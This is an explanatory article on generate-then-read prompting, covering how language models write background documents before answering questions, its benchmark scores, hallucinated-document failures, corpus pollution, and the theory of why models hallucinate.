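# Generate-then-read prompting (GenRead) and misinformation from hallucinated background documents

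## Answering questions from a document the model wrote

Generate-then-read prompting, or GenRead, is a method for getting a language model to answer factual questions without searching for sources. The model first writes a short, encyclopedia-style background document on the question, and then the same model or another one answers from that document. *Generate Rather than Retrieve* (Yu, Iter and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and included examples of its failures. One example asked who died in the first episode of the television series *Stranger Things*. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, wrote a passage in which the show's monster, the Demogorgon, kills a boy named Will Byers. The system then answered "Will Byers", but the correct answer is Benny Hammond.

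Someone who had never watched the series would find nothing odd in the passage, because Will Byers is a character and the monster does come after him in the first episode, "The Vanishing of Will Byers". But he only vanishes, and he is alive at the end of the season. An agent posing as a social worker shoots Benny Hammond in the local restaurant he owns. Looking up the answer did not guarantee getting it right, though. A rival system that searched Wikipedia answered "Barb", a character whom the monster kills later in the season, and one version of the answer key lists her as a correct answer too.

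The task in this example is open-domain question answering, which means answering factual questions without being given a document that contains the answer. When GenRead appeared, the standard approach was retrieve-then-read. A retriever picks a small number of passages from a large collection, and a reader, usually a language model, finds the answer in them. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) describes this approach and uses English Wikipedia as the collection, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. Generate-then-read keeps the reader but replaces the retriever with a generator, a language model that writes the passage. This passage is called a generated document, whether its contents are true or false.

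A generator with no search tool has only its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state from its trained weights. *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) compared its own 770-million-parameter reader, which was given Wikipedia passages, with an 11-billion-parameter model that answered from its weights alone. On one standard set of questions, the reader got 44.1% right and the larger model got 36.6%. GenRead rests on the idea that large models hold more knowledge than a direct question brings out, and that asking for a document brings out more of it.

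Sometimes a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question but writes a fluent paragraph anyway. A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or has no basis. Yu and colleagues warned that hallucinations in generated documents could lead to wrong answers. They also pointed out that people can curate a search corpus to make it trustworthy. A generated document can't be curated in advance because the model writes it only after someone asks the question.

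A hallucinated document is misinformation, which is false information regardless of intent, whereas disinformation is spread in order to deceive. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (Pan et al., 2023) applies this distinction to machine-written text. To imitate a propagandist, the researchers gave the model a false answer and asked for a document supporting it. To imitate an ordinary user, they gave it the question and asked for a background document, which is the GenRead request. The ordinary user doesn't want false information, but the model sometimes produces it anyway. A filter that refuses requests for propaganda would not be expected to block these cases, because the request may be as ordinary as a question about a television episode.

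### Two routes to harm

If the generator writes a false passage, the reader receives it in place of a retrieved one and can give a wrong answer. When Yu and colleagues compared retrieved and generated passages with InstructGPT as the reader, they put both into the prompt in the same format, so the layout did not show where a passage came from. *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a very similar method and notes that if the first step samples wrong facts, the answering step cannot detect the error and tends to give a wrong answer.

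A false passage does not always lead to a false answer, because the reader also has parametric knowledge and may have other passages to draw on. A knowledge conflict occurs when two documents support different answers, or when a document and the model's own knowledge do. How the reader resolves that conflict determines whether the falsehood appears in the answer. The protection is probably weakest when the same model writes and reads the passage, since the gap in knowledge that produced the falsehood is still there when the model reads it.

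A false generated document can also mislead other systems. If someone publishes it on a web page or a program stores it in a database, a different question-answering system may later retrieve it. This entry of false machine-written text into a collection that such systems search is called corpus pollution. It can affect even a retrieve-then-read system whose designers chose retrieval to avoid depending on a model's memory. Retrievers rank passages by how well they match the question, not by whether they are true, and a passage written to answer a question is likely to match it well. Pan and colleagues simulated corpus pollution and found that it lowered the accuracy of most of the systems they tested.

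Experiments on readers can measure the harm within a single pipeline. The harm from pollution also depends on how much false text people publish and whether search tools bring it up, among other things. Researchers can only assume values for these in a laboratory.

### Question sets, scores and standard components

Most of the research uses the same three collections of questions. *Natural Questions* (Redfield, Epstein and colleagues, 2019) contains real, anonymised Google queries, including the *Stranger Things* question. Annotators marked the answer to each on a Wikipedia page from the top five search results. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains questions by trivia enthusiasts, gathered from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. One example is which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War (*The Guns of Navarone*). WebQuestions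 contains questions from Google's search-suggestion service whose answers are entries in Freebase, a database of facts about people, places and things.

These question sets probably make a generator look better than it would on other questions. Sun and colleagues note that many language models are trained partly on Wikipedia, which is where annotators found the answers to Natural Questions. In a sample of 200 TriviaQA questions, Joshi and colleagues found that about 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. A model that writes reliable passages about topics Wikipedia covers may do worse on a local news story or a small company.

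The usual score for answers is exact match (EM), the percentage of answers that equal a listed correct answer after both are put in lower case and stripped of articles, punctuation and extra spaces. The score is so strict that GenRead's answer to a question about a British sitcom, "Geoffrey Palmer", counted as wrong because the answer key had "Geoffrey Dyson Palmer". An exact match score of 45 therefore does not mean that the other 55% of answers were misinformation.

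Recall@K scores the documents rather than the answer. It is the percentage of questions for which at least one of K documents contains a correct answer string. The measure is loose because a document can contain the string without answering the question. Joshi and colleagues cite a sentence describing *The Guns of Navarone* as a 1961 war film, which contains the answer to the Dodecanese question but does not support it. When they checked documents that contained the right string, the documents did answer the question for 79.7% of questions with Wikipedia pages and 75.4% with other web pages. A generated document can also contain the right name among several invented details and still count as a success, so a high Recall@K is weak evidence that the documents are true.

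Two retrievers come up again and again. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), the method of Karpukhin and colleagues, compares meanings. One neural network turns the question $q$ into a list of 768 numbers, another does the same for each passage $p$, and the similarity of the two is the dot product of the lists:

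$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^{\top} E_P(p)$$

"Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering" gives the example question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" The useful passage calls Sauron a villain and never uses the words "bad guy". BM25 would have trouble finding it, but DPR can represent "villain" and "bad guy" as similar vectors. On Natural Questions, DPR's top 20 passages included one with the answer string for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25.

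The standard trained reader is Izacard and Grave's Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD). It processes each passage separately with the question, then uses all the passages together to generate the answer. Each extra passage adds little enough computation that FiD can read a hundred at once. Its original training passages came from Wikipedia, so it had little training in rejecting false ones.

### Predecessors and contemporaries

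GenRead was one of several methods from 2021 and 2022 in which a model writes some text for itself before it answers. The closest ancestor is generated knowledge prompting, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, built for multiple-choice questions about everyday facts. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, wrote up to 20 short statements per question. A second model then tried the question with each statement in turn, and the choice that received the highest confidence won:

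$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a}\ \max_{0 \le m \le M}\ p(a \mid q_m)$$

Here $q_0$ is the question alone, $q_m$ is the question preceded by the $m$-th statement, and $M$ is the number of statements. In one example, the model had to judge whether golfers try to get a higher point total than others. Given only the question, it answered yes, but after the statement that the player with the lowest score wins, it correctly answered no. On a set of school science questions, the method raised the accuracy of a model that had no training on them from 44.9% to 55.0%.

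That formula doesn't measure whether a statement is true, so a false one is chosen if it makes the answering model confident enough. Liu and colleagues had two annotators label statements that had changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse, up to 50 from each of two question sets. The annotators judged 83% of them factually correct. Among the statements that misled the model and that the annotators also considered harmful, 86% were false. The sample is small and contains only statements that changed whether the answer was right, so 83% is not a general accuracy rate for GPT-3. Still, the study showed a link between false statements and wrong answers a year before GenRead.

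In chain-of-thought prompting, from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the model writes out reasoning steps before its answer. Asked how many apples a cafeteria has after using 20 of its 23 and buying 6 more, the model writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Every number comes from the question or from arithmetic, so a reader can check the steps directly. A background document adds facts that aren't in the question, and checking those requires another source. Wei and colleagues also tested whether their gains on maths problems came merely from activating relevant knowledge. When the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, the gains disappeared. The two methods overlap, however, because a chain of thought can also include recalled facts. For a question about whether a pear would sink in water, one of the paper's chains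 starts from the density of a pear, which could be recalled wrongly.

Sun and colleagues had the model recite a passage from memory before answering, and they explained the idea using the example of a student taking a closed-book exam. A student asked for the tenth decimal of π has probably never read a sentence stating that digit, but may remember the textbook line that gives the first ten decimals and can count along it to the 5. A language model is in a similar position because it was trained to continue ordinary text.

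"Recitation-Augmented Language Models" compared recitation with chain-of-thought prompting on HotpotQA, whose questions each need facts from more than one article. Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model scored an exact match of 20.5 when it answered directly, 23.7 with chain-of-thought prompting and 26.5 with recitation. Recitation and chain of thought both took a majority vote over 20 attempts, which makes the comparison between them more even. Direct answering did not use voting, so voting may account for part of their lead over it.

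Voting helps only if the recitations differ. Random sampling makes them more varied, but it also makes false facts more likely. So Sun and colleagues randomly sampled only the heading of a Wikipedia-style passage, then had the model write the passage using its most probable words.

In *Context Generation Improves Open Domain Question Answering*, Su, Patwary and colleagues (2022) used nearly the same two steps as GenRead. They prompted a model to write a context for the question, prompted the same model to answer from it, and combined the results over several contexts. Exact match on TriviaQA rose to 68.6%, from 55.3% for earlier methods without search, and was about level with systems that used search. GenRead differs from the others in this group mainly by treating the generated text as a replacement for a search result. Its documents can go to any reader that accepts retrieved passages,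 including a trained one such as FiD.

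## How GenRead works and how it scored on benchmarks

Yu and colleagues tested two versions of GenRead. In the zero-shot version, InstructGPT writes a document and uses it to answer the question, with no training on the question set. In the supervised version, InstructGPT writes ten documents for each question, and a much smaller reader model trained on the question set uses them to answer. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, because this training raises scores a lot wherever the documents come from.

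### One model, two prompts

In the zero-shot version, the first prompt is "Generate a background document from Wikipedia to answer the given question", followed by the question. InstructGPT could not open Wikipedia, so the phrase could only steer it towards the kind of Wikipedia text it had seen in training. Yu and colleagues had 30 computer science students write prompts and scored each prompt on 200 questions by how often the documents contained a correct answer. The prompt above scored highest, at 66%. Replacing "Wikipedia" with "web" lowered the score to 64%, and "Retrieve a Wikipedia article to address the posed question" scored 59.5%. The researchers' cost estimate assumes that each document is 55 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, or roughly 40 words.

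The second prompt goes to the same model. One wording is "Refer to the passage below and answer the following question with just one entity", followed by the passage, the question and the words "The answer is". This wording includes no warning that the passage might be wrong and no option to say "I don't know". Yu and colleagues tried three wordings of this prompt and averaged the scores.

InstructGPT writes the document by greedy decoding, taking the most probable next token at each step. The same question should therefore produce the same document on every run, which makes the experiment easier to repeat. GenRead then estimates the probability of an answer from this one document rather than from all the documents the model could have written.

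The table gives the exact match scores, with InstructGPT as the reader in every row.

| What InstructGPT read | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 20.9 | 57.5 | 18.6 |
| BM25 passage | 19.7 | 52.2 | 15.8 |
| DPR passage | 29.1 | 53.8 | 20.2 |
| Google result | 28.8 | 58.8 | 20.4 |
| Its own document (GenRead) | 28.0 | 59.0 | 24.6 |

Writing a document first added 7.1 points on Natural Questions, 1.5 on TriviaQA and 6.0 on WebQuestions, an average of about 4.9. Yu and colleagues report an average gain of 6.9, which matches neither these numbers nor their appendix, where results for a single reading prompt give about 5.2. They say they revised the main table in the paper's second version to average over prompts, so 6.9 may come from the first version.

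GenRead clearly beat Google only on WebQuestions. Its 0.2-point lead on TriviaQA is too small to mean much, and Google scored higher there with one of the three reading prompts, 60.3 to 58.5. The comparison also favours a generator because each search method supplied only one document. DPR's top passage contained a correct answer for only 44.6% of Natural Questions, and a bad passage can lower scores. InstructGPT did worse on all three datasets with BM25's passage than with no document.

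The researchers also tested GenRead on fact checking and conversation. On FEVER, a set of statements to judge true or false, it raised accuracy from 77.6% to 80.4%. They write that GenRead matched search on Natural Questions and one fact-checking dataset and beat it on every other benchmark, but their table shows Google search ahead on FEVER, at 82.9%.

### Ten documents and a trained reader

Retrieve-then-read systems usually improve as they read more passages, because each extra passage may contain the answer. Generated documents can offer the same benefit only if they differ in content, and running the same prompt ten times doesn't achieve this. Yu and colleagues tried nucleus sampling, which picks each token at random from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 95%. Every document still comes from the same prompt and so from the same probabilities, so the documents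 tend to repeat the facts the model is most likely to generate, in different words.

One of their examples is a question about what type of music Mozart composed, which has five accepted answers, including opera, chamber music and ballet. By the researchers' count, nine of ten sampled documents contained "chamber music" and none contained any of the other answers. (Several mention "operas", which the count seems to have missed because the answer key has the singular.)

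Their solution was to change the prompt for each document by putting different examples in front of the question:

1. InstructGPT writes one document for every question in the training set, which has about 79,000 questions in the case of Natural Questions. A BM25 passage can be used instead.
2. GPT-3 turns each question and its document into an embedding, a list of 12,288 numbers that represents their content.
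3. An algorithm called K-means sorts the embeddings into $K$ clusters, where $K$ is the number of documents wanted per question.
4. For each cluster, the system picks five question-document pairs at random and puts them in the prompt as demonstrations, followed by the new question. InstructGPT then writes one document, so $K$ clusters produce $K$ documents.
5. A Fusion-in-Decoder reader, which the researchers fine-tuned on generated documents for the training questions, reads all the new documents and answers.

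K-means looks for cluster centres that lie as close as possible to the embeddings around them. If $e_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th pair and $\mu_c$ is the centre of cluster $c$, it tries to minimise

$$\sum_i \min_{c}\ \lVert e_i - \mu_c \rVert^2$$

Examples from different clusters are meant to steer the model towards different material, but nobody names the clusters or chooses their topics. For the Mozart question, the ten documents from this method contained "chamber music" seven times, "opera" twice and "classical music" once.

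With the larger reader, clustering beat plain sampling by a little over two points of exact match on average. Some of that gain comes just from showing varied examples. When Yu and colleagues picked the five pairs from the whole training set, regardless of cluster, exact match fell by only about one point on each question set. The procedure doesn't check whether the demonstration documents are true, so false ones can also be used as examples.

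The main supervised results use a 3-billion-parameter reader and ten documents. The table also includes the published score of the original Fusion-in-Decoder, which used a smaller reader and 100 passages.

| Documents | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 DPR passages, smaller reader | 51.4 | 67.6 | 50.5 |
| 10 DPR passages | 50.1 | 66.3 | 50.8 |
| 10 Google results | 45.0 | 70.1 | 53.6 |
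| 10 generated documents (GenRead) | 45.6 | 71.6 | 54.4 |
| Generated and retrieved documents merged | 54.0 | 74.3 | 56.2 |

In their abstract, Yu and colleagues report that GenRead beats retrieve-then-read by 4.0 points on TriviaQA and 3.9 on WebQuestions. Those figures compare it with the smaller reader in the top row. GenRead still leads when its own reader is given ten DPR passages instead, by 5.3 and 3.6 points. Its lead over Google is much smaller, between 0.6 and 1.5 points.

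On Natural Questions, GenRead scored 4.5 points lower than DPR. Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to questions whose answers change over time, which earlier research put at about 16.5% of the set. For example, the 2018 answer key lists Selena Gomez as the person with the most Instagram followers, but GenRead answered Cristiano Ronaldo, which was correct by the time of the experiment. Yu and colleagues checked 100 predictions by hand and found that 13 of the 51 marked wrong involved time-dependent questions.

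Google's search results support this explanation, since they were also more recent than the answer key and did badly on Natural Questions. The researchers cite another system that lost 4.4 points when it switched from the 2018 version of Wikipedia to the 2021 version. Neither result shows how GenRead would have scored against an up-to-date key. Some of DPR's lead may be real, because the answer key and DPR's passages both come from Wikipedia.

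### What changes as the number of documents grows

Recall@K, which looks for a correct answer string in K documents, shows where generation is strong and where it runs out.

| Source of documents | Natural Questions, K = 1 | K = 20 | TriviaQA, K = 1 | K = 20 | WebQuestions, K = 1 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 44.6 | 79.5 | 53.2 | 79.0 | 45.4 | 75.2 |
| GenRead, sampling | 40.1 | 70.6 | 65.1 | 83.8 | 49.5 | 74.4 |
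| GenRead, clustering | 48.0 | 74.5 | 69.6 | 85.1 | 54.5 | 75.4 |

With clustering, the first generated document is more likely to contain the answer than the first retrieved passage on all three datasets. By the twentieth document, a 3.4-point lead on Natural Questions has become a 5-point deficit, and a 9-point lead on WebQuestions has almost vanished. Retrieved passages can come from different articles by different people, but generated documents all come from the same model. If the model has learned something false about the question, all twenty documents may repeat the mistake. Agreement among generated documents is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources.

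Recall@K gives full credit for one correct answer even when a question has several, so Yu and colleagues also measured answer coverage, the percentage of accepted answers that appear in ten documents. They write that generated text tends to have lower coverage because it is less varied. Their table shows lower coverage only in the comparison with DPR on Natural Questions, where GenRead with clustering covered 61.7% and DPR 67.9%. GenRead covered more than DPR on WebQuestions (62.1% to 58.8%) and, when alternative names for the same answer weren't counted separately, on TriviaQA (76.5% to 67.3%).

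Generated documents can also be easier for the reader model to use. The researchers checked how often the model answered correctly when both the retrieved and the generated documents contained a correct answer. On TriviaQA, it did so 80.2% of the time with DPR passages and 86.8% with clustered GenRead documents. On Natural Questions, the difference was under one point, and documents from plain sampling did worse than DPR passages.

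For the question of which city Zeus was the patron god of, DPR retrieved a passage that mentions a festival at the sanctuary of Zeus at Olympia. InstructGPT wrote that Zeus was the patron god of the city of Olympia, which states the answer in the words of the question. A false document can be just as direct, but the readability test excludes such cases because it uses only questions for which the documents contain the right answer.

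These results depend on a large generator. Yu and colleagues compared InstructGPT models of 150 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Scores on TriviaQA and WebQuestions rose with each increase in size, but only the largest model's documents beat DPR passages. Scores also varied by model family. On TriviaQA, the reader scored 62.1 with documents from OPT, an open model from Meta, which was four points below DPR. It scored 72.6 with documents from Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code.

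The highest scores in the supervised table come from merging generated and retrieved documents. On Natural Questions, the merged set beat DPR alone by 3.9 points, even though generated documents alone scored lower than DPR. The two sources must therefore fail on partly different questions. To check whether the gain came only from giving the reader model more text, the researchers also replaced ten DPR passages with ten generated ones, and accuracy still rose.

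The researchers estimate that generating ten documents takes about 3,000 times as much computation as searching an existing index. But building DPR's index of Wikipedia takes a large amount of computation up front, so generation uses less in total for up to about 2,400 questions.

### Why writing first might help

GenRead improves on direct answering without adding any information from outside the model. Yu and colleagues suggest that writing a document resembles the model's original training task and so makes better use of what the model learned in training. Generated documents also contain the answer more often than top search results. They suggest this is because DPR encodes the question and the passage separately, while a generator can take every word of the question into account as it writes each word of the document. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't isolate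 either cause.

Later work supports the premise that models store more facts than their answers show. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that when a model's most probable answer is wrong, the correct one may still be among its improbable answers. Rewarding the model's rare correct answers during training made its recall more reliable without teaching it new facts.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested more directly why writing first helps. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without writing out their reasoning, and asked them mostly simple questions that called for a single fact. Writing out the reasoning helped even though the questions required little of it. They then ran controlled experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash to find out why.

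Part of the benefit did not depend on the content of the reasoning. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy still rose above the score without reasoning, from 20.6% to 26.2% on one question set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The extra text gives the model more computation before it answers.

The facts in the reasoning helped as well. Gekhman and colleagues extracted them, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with its reasoning switched off. The model did better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. For instance, it answered wrongly when first asked for the tenth king of Nepal, but correctly named Birendra when given a list of facts about the earlier kings. A GenRead document probably works in a similar way when it surrounds the answer with related facts,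 though the experiment used reasoning text rather than background documents.

Attempts that contained false facts were more likely to end in a wrong answer. The researchers used a version of Gemini with web search to check the facts in 100 attempts at each question. On the first question set, 41.4% of attempts with only correct facts ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Much of that gap probably arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. Among attempts at the same question, the gap was considerably smaller but remained.

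### What the scores leave out

Yu and colleagues acknowledge several limits besides hallucination. People can update a retrieve-then-read system by adding documents to its collection, but GenRead is limited to knowledge from the model's training data, and updating it would probably require retraining. The low diversity of generated documents could also bias answers towards common names and terms. The researchers tested only three large models as generators, so the findings might not apply to others.

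Recall@K and exact match also don't measure whether the rest of a document is true, a limit that matters more for misinformation. One question in the paper asks for the collection of districts to the east of the Jordan River, and the accepted answers are "Jordan" and "Golan Heights". InstructGPT wrote that these districts are known as the West Bank, which is on the other side of the river, and incorrectly added that the West Bank borders Egypt. The document still counts as a success because it contains the word "Jordan", and so would almost any document that repeated the question. The researchers counted all ten sampled documents as containing the answer.

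Clustering made the documents more varied, but some of the added details were false. One document about Mozart that contains the word "opera" also describes his unhappy arranged marriage to his cousin Maria Anna, known as Nannerl. Nannerl was his sister. A document can contain errors like this even when the final answer is right. The document used for the correct answer "Geoffrey Palmer" also wrongly credits the actor as a writer on the sitcom. Such errors do little damage if the system discards the document after answering, but they matter more if the document ends up in a search corpus.

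Recall@K also doesn't distinguish documents that omit the answer from documents that give a wrong one. For a question about who played the judge in *Good Will Hunting*, DPR retrieved a passage that listed some of the film's stars but not the actor in question, James P. Flynn. InstructGPT wrote that Robert Sean Leonard played the judge, which is false. Both documents count as misses, so a generator and a retriever with the same Recall@K could expose readers to very different amounts of misinformation.

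Average scores also don't show how many correct answers become wrong when a document is added. Yu, Heyman and colleagues, a different research group from GenRead's, measured this for a related technique in *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods* (2026). They gave seven open models multiple-choice medical questions and inserted a one-sentence explanation that the same model had written without seeing the final question or the options. Five of the models improved, by 0.3 to 3.7 points.

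Google's Gemma 27B rose from 67.0% to 69.5% because the explanations turned a wrong answer into a right one in 5.9% of trials and a right answer into a wrong one in 3.4%. The researchers tested whether such gains showed that the explanations consistently moved the model towards correct answers, or could have come from disturbing it at random. They could not rule out random disturbance for Gemma. A GenRead document is more closely aimed at the question, so the balance may be better. But even with a 1.5-point gain on TriviaQA, InstructGPT may have missed many questions that it would have got right if it hadn't written a document first.

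### What became of the method

Researchers soon began using generated documents to supplement search. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Self-Generated Documents for Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Large Language Models*, called combining the two a promising strategy and found that some kinds of generated document help more than others. *From Retrieval to Generation* (2025) tested combinations with newer reader models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families and varied whether the retrieved or the generated text came first.

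Like GenRead, *ZeroSearch* (2025) replaced the search engine with a language model, but it did so to train search agents, which are models that learn to issue queries and use the results. Training an agent can take an enormous number of searches, and commercial search engines charge for them. *ZeroSearch* fine-tuned a language model to imitate the search engine during training, writing either useful or deliberately unhelpful documents depending on a few words in the prompt. The prompt also included the correct answer, so the useful documents, unlike GenRead's, didn't have to rely on the model's memory.

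In *SSRL*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed self-search, a closer descendant of GenRead, for small open models. The model writes a search query, invents the search results from memory and then answers, all in one continuous text. In training, it earns a reward for a correct final answer and a smaller one for keeping to the format. The reward does not depend on whether the invented results are true.

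After this training, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B using self-search averaged 43.1 on exact match across six question sets. The same model without the training scored 39.2 with Google results, and the best version trained with *ZeroSearch* scored 41.5 with Google. The comparison with the untrained model is uneven because the self-search model had trained on questions from two of the six sets. On TriviaQA, the *ZeroSearch* version with Google scored higher than the self-search model, 68.2 to 62.6.

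Fan and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 8B attempt each TriviaQA question 1,024 times, and at least one attempt was right for 81.2% of the questions. But across the question sets, the accuracy of the most common answer improved only slightly as the number of attempts grew. The researchers suggest that the same wrong answers may keep recurring.

The paper's most useful comparison keeps the trained model fixed and replaces its invented search results with real ones. The table shows average exact match over the six sets, using the best of three settings for real search.

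| Model after self-search training | Invented results | Real results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.2 | 41.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 26.0 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.2 | 47.9 |

Three of the four models did clearly better with real results, and Qwen2.5 7B gained almost 18 points. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception. Fan and colleagues suggest that the search results it invents may differ too much from real ones, which would make it hard for a model trained on its own text to use text from other sources. All four are small models from 2024. Much larger models know more, so real results might help them less on questions about settled facts.

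## Why a generated document can be false: the theory

Yu and colleagues describe GenRead with a formula for the probability of an answer:

$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_i p(a \mid d_i, q)\, p(d_i \mid q)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ is a possible answer, and $d_i$ is a document the generator could write. The term $p(d_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the generator writes that document, and $p(a \mid d_i, q)$ is the probability that the reader gives answer $a$ after reading it. Multiplying these two probabilities for each possible document and adding the results gives the overall probability of the answer.

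Nobody can compute this sum, because a generator could write far too many different documents. Zero-shot GenRead replaces it with a single document, $\hat{d}$:

$$p(a \mid q) \approx p(a \mid \hat{d}, q)$$

The approximation omits the document's probability, so it treats $\hat{d}$ as the only document the model could have written. In principle $\hat{d}$ is the most probable document, but the zero-shot experiments used greedy decoding, which can miss it because a likely first word sometimes leads to unlikely text.

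An invented example shows what this can cost. Suppose a generator could write only three documents in response to a question: A with probability 0.40, B with 0.35 and C with 0.25. Document A supports a wrong answer, while B and C both support the right one. If the reader always gives the answer its document supports, the full sum is

$$p(\text{right}) = 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60, \qquad p(\text{wrong}) = 0.40$$

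The full sum favours the right answer, but a system that reads only the most likely document gives the wrong one. The reader's input also leaves out the generator's uncertainty. It contains the text of document A but not its probability of 0.40, and the text would be the same if that probability were 0.99.

The shortcut can also help. If A were true and B and C shared the same false answer, reading only A would give the right answer and the full sum would not. Either way, the system loses the information that the generator was split between different answers.

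Voting over several randomly sampled documents recovers some of the lost accuracy. Sun and colleagues, for example, took a majority vote over 20 recitations. With 20 random documents from the invented example, the right answer would win about 76% of the time and tie another 12%. GenRead's supervised version reads ten documents, but its clustered prompts are designed to change the probabilities, so those ten are not a random sample from the distribution in the formula.

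Even a sum over all possible documents only reflects the probabilities the generator assigns to them. If a model gives 90% of its probability to documents that repeat a falsehood, summing over every document won't correct the error.

### Generating valid text is harder than recognising it

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech explain why a model would give much probability to false text. They start with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a large body of text. They show that the resulting "base model" can be expected to produce falsehoods even if the training text contains none.

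The argument connects generating valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can be used to make this judgement by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a cutoff. If these judgements are often wrong, the model must also generate errors often.

To make this precise, they take a finite set of plausible texts and split it into valid texts $\mathcal{V}$ and errors $\mathcal{E}$. Half of the items in the judge's test come from the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The cutoff is $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of test items the judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, then

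$$\mathrm{err} \ \ge\ 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the cutoff and their total probability in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because a model with a large gap could lower its training loss by rescaling its probabilities. The bound's main assumption is that the training distribution contains no errors. The bound doesn't depend on the model's architecture.

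The proof deals separately with the judge's two possible mistakes:

- If the judge accepts a false text, the model gives that text a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The text makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears there.
- If the judge rejects a valid text, the model has given that text too little probability. A calibrated model still puts about as much total probability below the cutoff as the training distribution does. Valid texts can take up at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of it, and the rest has to go to errors.

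Birthdays are the standard example. If someone's birthday isn't in the training text, no pattern separates the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so the judge does badly and the bound is high. Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to give a date only if it knew the answer, and it gave three different wrong dates.

### Facts that appear only once

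For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues replace the judge's error rate with something that one could count in the training data. The singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \ \ge\ \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

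where $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers that any of the questions has (364 for birthdays). Facts seen once matter because they indicate how many facts the model has never seen. The idea comes from Alan Turing: the share of a sample that consists of one-off items estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If a birdwatcher's notebook is full of species recorded only once, the next bird may well be a species that isn't in it.

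Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. That figure leaves out the formula's smaller terms. With those terms included and perfect calibration, the lower bound is about 19% for a billion training examples, but only about 8% for a million.

The theorem assumes that each question has one right answer, which can be written in only one way and is picked at random, independently of every other answer. It also assumes that the questions in the training data come from the same distribution as the questions users ask. Kalai and colleagues call this second assumption unrealistic and say that error rates may be even higher when it doesn't hold.

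Many real facts are less arbitrary than birthdays; a model can often guess a person's nationality from their name, for example. Repetition does not guarantee accuracy. Books and articles tend to be mentioned in many places, yet models have often invented references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their paper, that the cause is a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

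Kalai and Vempala (2023) gave an earlier form of the result, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They also constructed a calibrated algorithm that hallucinates at close to the minimum rate, which shows that a much higher bound cannot be proved in general. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship empirically, focusing on its direction rather than its exact size. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), their simulations showed that changing how much of the training set was novel changed hallucination as the theory predicts.

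### Grading that rewards guesses

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it helpful and accurate, partly by teaching it to say when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage it from saying so. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded this way, and the other gave partial credit for expressing uncertainty.

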